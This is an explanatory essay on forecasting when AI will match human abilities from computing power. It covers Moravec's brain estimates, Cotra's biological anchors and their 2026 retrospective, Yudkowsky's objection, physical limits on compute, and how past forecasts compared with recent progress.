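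A better version of the reply is that posing problems and building theories are separate abilities. People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026 and defined most of the concepts in them. A large part of mathematicians' work is developing concepts that make results understandable. Subtracting three from two, as Hindustan Times points out, makes no sense until someone has thought of negative numbers. Lean can check that a proof using negative numbers is valid, but not whether they were worth inventing.

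There may be indirect ways to test a new concept. Tao argued in a 2026 lecture, which McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first and more on giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". One sign of a good concept is that it shortens many proofs, and a program can measure length, so training could reward a model for definitions that shorten a whole library of proofs. In the sciences, a program could reward theories that predict correctly under changed conditions. Neither measure would be complete, since a short proof can be obscure and an accurate theory can be too complicated to understand.

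Whether machines can do this well is a harder question than whether they can prove theorems. In Prime Intellect's trial in May, coding agents failed to improve on the baseline when they had to use only new ideas. The mathematical results since then are a reason not to treat that failure as a permanent limit, but they test a different ability. Strong evidence would be a concept that a machine introduced without being asked and that mathematicians adopted because it made their own problems easier.

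## Forecasts that turn computing power into dates

Anyone who uses computing power to predict when machines will match people has to assume how far brute force can make up for inefficiency. The forecast depends partly on how fast computing power grows, which researchers can measure. They also have to guess how much machine computation it takes to match a given amount of human thinking or learning. If machines are a million times less efficient than people, they need a million times as much compute, which delays the date by eight or nine years if compute grows fivefold a year.

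### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

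Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. By his reckoning, Deep Blue had a thirtieth of that power and played about as well as Kasparov. This fits his estimate if Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible but had no way to measure.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's target. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so AI would not arrive until enough computing power cost about $1,000. He expected this in the 2020s.

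Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls putting it at 1 trillion operations a second in the early 1970s, 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, when he began to compare volumes instead of counting neurons. By then he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2030.

The hardware forecast was good, since the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate comes close to the target. But the estimate assumed very efficient software, and without it no gaming card can do everything a person can. In an essay for Edge, Moravec noted that a more detailed imitation of the brain might need much more computing power.

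He also underestimated how much computing power learning would take. He expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training and copy the results into many robots. A computer that powerful would have needed about 160 years for Grok 4's training run. Developers now use machines that cost billions of dollars for training, because they can copy the results to millions of users.

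### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the cost of training at the centre of her forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI explains the method in a guide to the report:

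1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Lower that figure as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
3. Estimate the price of compute. She assumed that it would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold.
4. Estimate how much developers will spend. She assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the yearly output of the world's largest economy.

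The forecast date is when developers can afford the compute they need. The first step is to estimate how much they need, which involves converting biological computation into machine computation. For this step, Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors.

The lifetime anchor compares training a model with a person growing up. Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain does in about 32 years by 1,000, partly because models already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. She then ruled out amounts of computation so small that some company would already have succeeded with them, which raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

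The three neural-network anchors start from the brain's speed and use this formula:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the number of operations the model does to process one second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central figure for the brain. *D* is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word and years for learning a profession. Cotra used typical horizons of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year, and considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

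The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but that each training example lasts years. It also assumes that researchers have to search for the learning algorithm with an enormous training run. Byrnes thinks they can find the algorithm themselves, so his estimate is less than a hundred-billionth of the anchor's.

The evolution anchor covers all the calculation in animal brains since the first neurons.

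| Anchor | Median compute needed (FLOP) | Year reached with fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2027 |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds | 10³¹ | 2031 |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 2035 |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 3×10³⁴ | 2036 |
| Neural network, horizon of a year | 10³⁸ | 2041 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2046 |

The last column only extends a trend from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, assuming that algorithms stop improving. It is not part of Cotra's forecast.

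Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. The Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Repeating evolution by brute force

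The evolution anchor is the purest brute-force estimate, because it assumes that human designers can do no better than natural selection. Cotra supposed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a tiny worm, doing about 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have done 10²⁵ operations a second, for a total of 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million years.

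This is 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4, which in July 2026 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If compute grows fivefold a year, closing the gap would take about 20.5 years. Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold growth gives 18 to 24 years. If an undisclosed run in 2026 used ten times as much compute as Grok 4's, closing the gap at fivefold growth would take 19 years from that run.

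But performance per dollar has risen only about 1.5-fold a year. Unless training runs became much longer, spending on a single run would have to grow by a factor of tens of billions over those two decades, which no economy could afford. With a fixed budget, the wait would be more than 80 years. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, written in 2021, started from budgets and concluded that projects costing $1 billion to $100 billion might reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP within 20 to 50 years, which is at least ten million times too little.

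At Colossus 2's efficiency, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in almost 8,000 years. The 10⁴¹ estimate leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment, with its weather, food and predators.

Cold Takes, a blog that summarised Cotra's report for general readers, says that even such extreme amounts of computing power will probably become affordable this century if her projected trends continue. This forecast depends partly on better algorithms, so it does not rely on brute force alone.

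### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that comparisons with biology cannot produce a date, because the amount of a resource that biology uses does not determine how much a different method needs. For example, a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when human-level AI would arrive by asking when computers would have 20 watts. Evolution searched through random variation, while AI developers calculate how to change each parameter, which takes much less computation. The computing power needed therefore depends on the method, which nobody knows in advance.

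His essay begins with Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which he describes as predicting strong AI for around 2010. Moravec's estimate at the time was 10 trillion operations a second. Several supercomputers had passed that by the early 2000s, but strong AI did not follow.

One reply is that the anchors can still show roughly how late AI might arrive. Epoch AI notes that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on AI's arrival. Developers who find a cheaper method will build it sooner. But Yudkowsky objects to treating 2050 as the middle of the forecast, because a better method would probably come first.

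The reply is also stronger for some anchors than for others. Evolution produced human intelligence, so there is reason to think that repeating it would be enough. The lifetime anchor does not set an upper limit on the computing power needed, because the brain learns with an algorithm that developers do not have.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithms. It measures progress in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from using it more efficiently. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year. The actual figure was 10.7-fold, with 3.6-fold from additional compute and 3.0-fold from better algorithms. (The 3.6 is lower than Epoch AI's fivefold figure for leading language models.)

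Over six years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies computing power by about 2,200. Better algorithms supply a further factor of about 700, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or about 1.5 million times in total. By this measure, AI has already become a million times more powerful since GPT-3. It can now prove famous theorems, but a millionfold increase in effective compute was not enough for it to match professionals on most freelance projects.

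Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly, and said she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other. Later research found faster progress at the frontier than on easy tasks like image classification.

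That one mistake mattered more than the choice of anchor. According to the retrospective, keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. But when the analyst John Crox put newer growth figures into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

The lifetime anchor's median was probably too low. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, ten times that median, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The higher anchors remain untested.

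The retrospective partly supports Yudkowsky's objection. It finds that he was right to expect AI before the 2050s, but that progress has been smooth and measurable, without the change of method he expected.

### What could stop the growth

Other critics thought Cotra's dates were too early. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that hardware will improve more slowly than she assumed, and that single guesses for the growth rates hide much of the uncertainty. A millionfold or billionfold increase in actual calculation could run into several limits.

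Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI used all of the world's AI compute, its own compute would grow seven- to tenfold, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the recent rate. After that, it could grow only as fast as the world's supply. If supply grew 2.5-fold a year, training runs would reach the evolution anchor about 36 years after Grok 4 instead of 20.

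Training runs have also been getting longer. According to Epoch AI, this accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and an end to the trend could slow growth after 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but they would then reach the limit on supply sooner.

At today's prices, a million machines like Colossus 2 would cost about $36 quadrillion, or roughly 300 years of the world's economic output. If performance per dollar kept improving at its recent pace, the cost would fall to $36 billion in 34 years.

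A million such machines would draw about 950 terawatts, more than 250 times the world's average electricity use. A billion would need more than five times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Large increases in computing power therefore depend mostly on using less energy per operation.

Physics limits how much more energy-efficient ordinary circuits can become. Colossus 2 uses about 4×10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 140 million times the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. An ordinary circuit erases many bits in each operation. If it erases 100, energy efficiency can improve by a factor of at most 1.4 million.

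A millionfold increase with the same power supply would therefore need chips close to the physical limit. A billionfold increase would need chips at the limit and about 700 times as much power, or nearly a fifth of the world's current electricity. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle do better, but nobody has built one that could replace today's AI chips.

These limits restrict how much calculation hardware can do, but not how efficiently algorithms use it. They do not rule out a millionfold increase in effective compute, but more of that increase would have to come from better algorithms as hardware approached its limits.

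### The record of the forecasters

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

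The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

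Not every forecast was far off. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were close to the results on most benchmarks. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on total economic output or employment.

Todd's comparison is good evidence that people underestimated how quickly AI would gain certain skills, especially in mathematics and programming. It does not show how much a given increase in compute improves those skills, because better algorithms and better data also contributed. Nor does it show how much more progress in each of the three AI would need to do all the work that people do.

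Forecasters can agree on how fast computing power will grow and still disagree about whether it will lead to transformative AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gave about 35% when it used the superforecasters' own predictions for inputs such as spending and the price of compute. The superforecasters evidently did not accept that so much computing power would be enough, or expected some other obstacle.

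The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from April and May. Participants forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

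The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Its members also expected AI to be able to complete software tasks of three to four hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. A new model passed three hours while the survey was still open. This suggests that the later dates may also be too cautious, but the evidence is weak because the broader milestone covers every kind of office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the 2022 tournament, found that accuracy on short-term questions did little to show whose long-term views of risk were most credible.

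The panel's definition allows the AI to cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 would have exceeded this limit, since each game cost about 19 times the most that a human tester received. But the definition sets no limit on the data, electricity or money used in training. A model that learned a profession from a million times as much experience as a person needs would still qualify if it was cheap enough to run.
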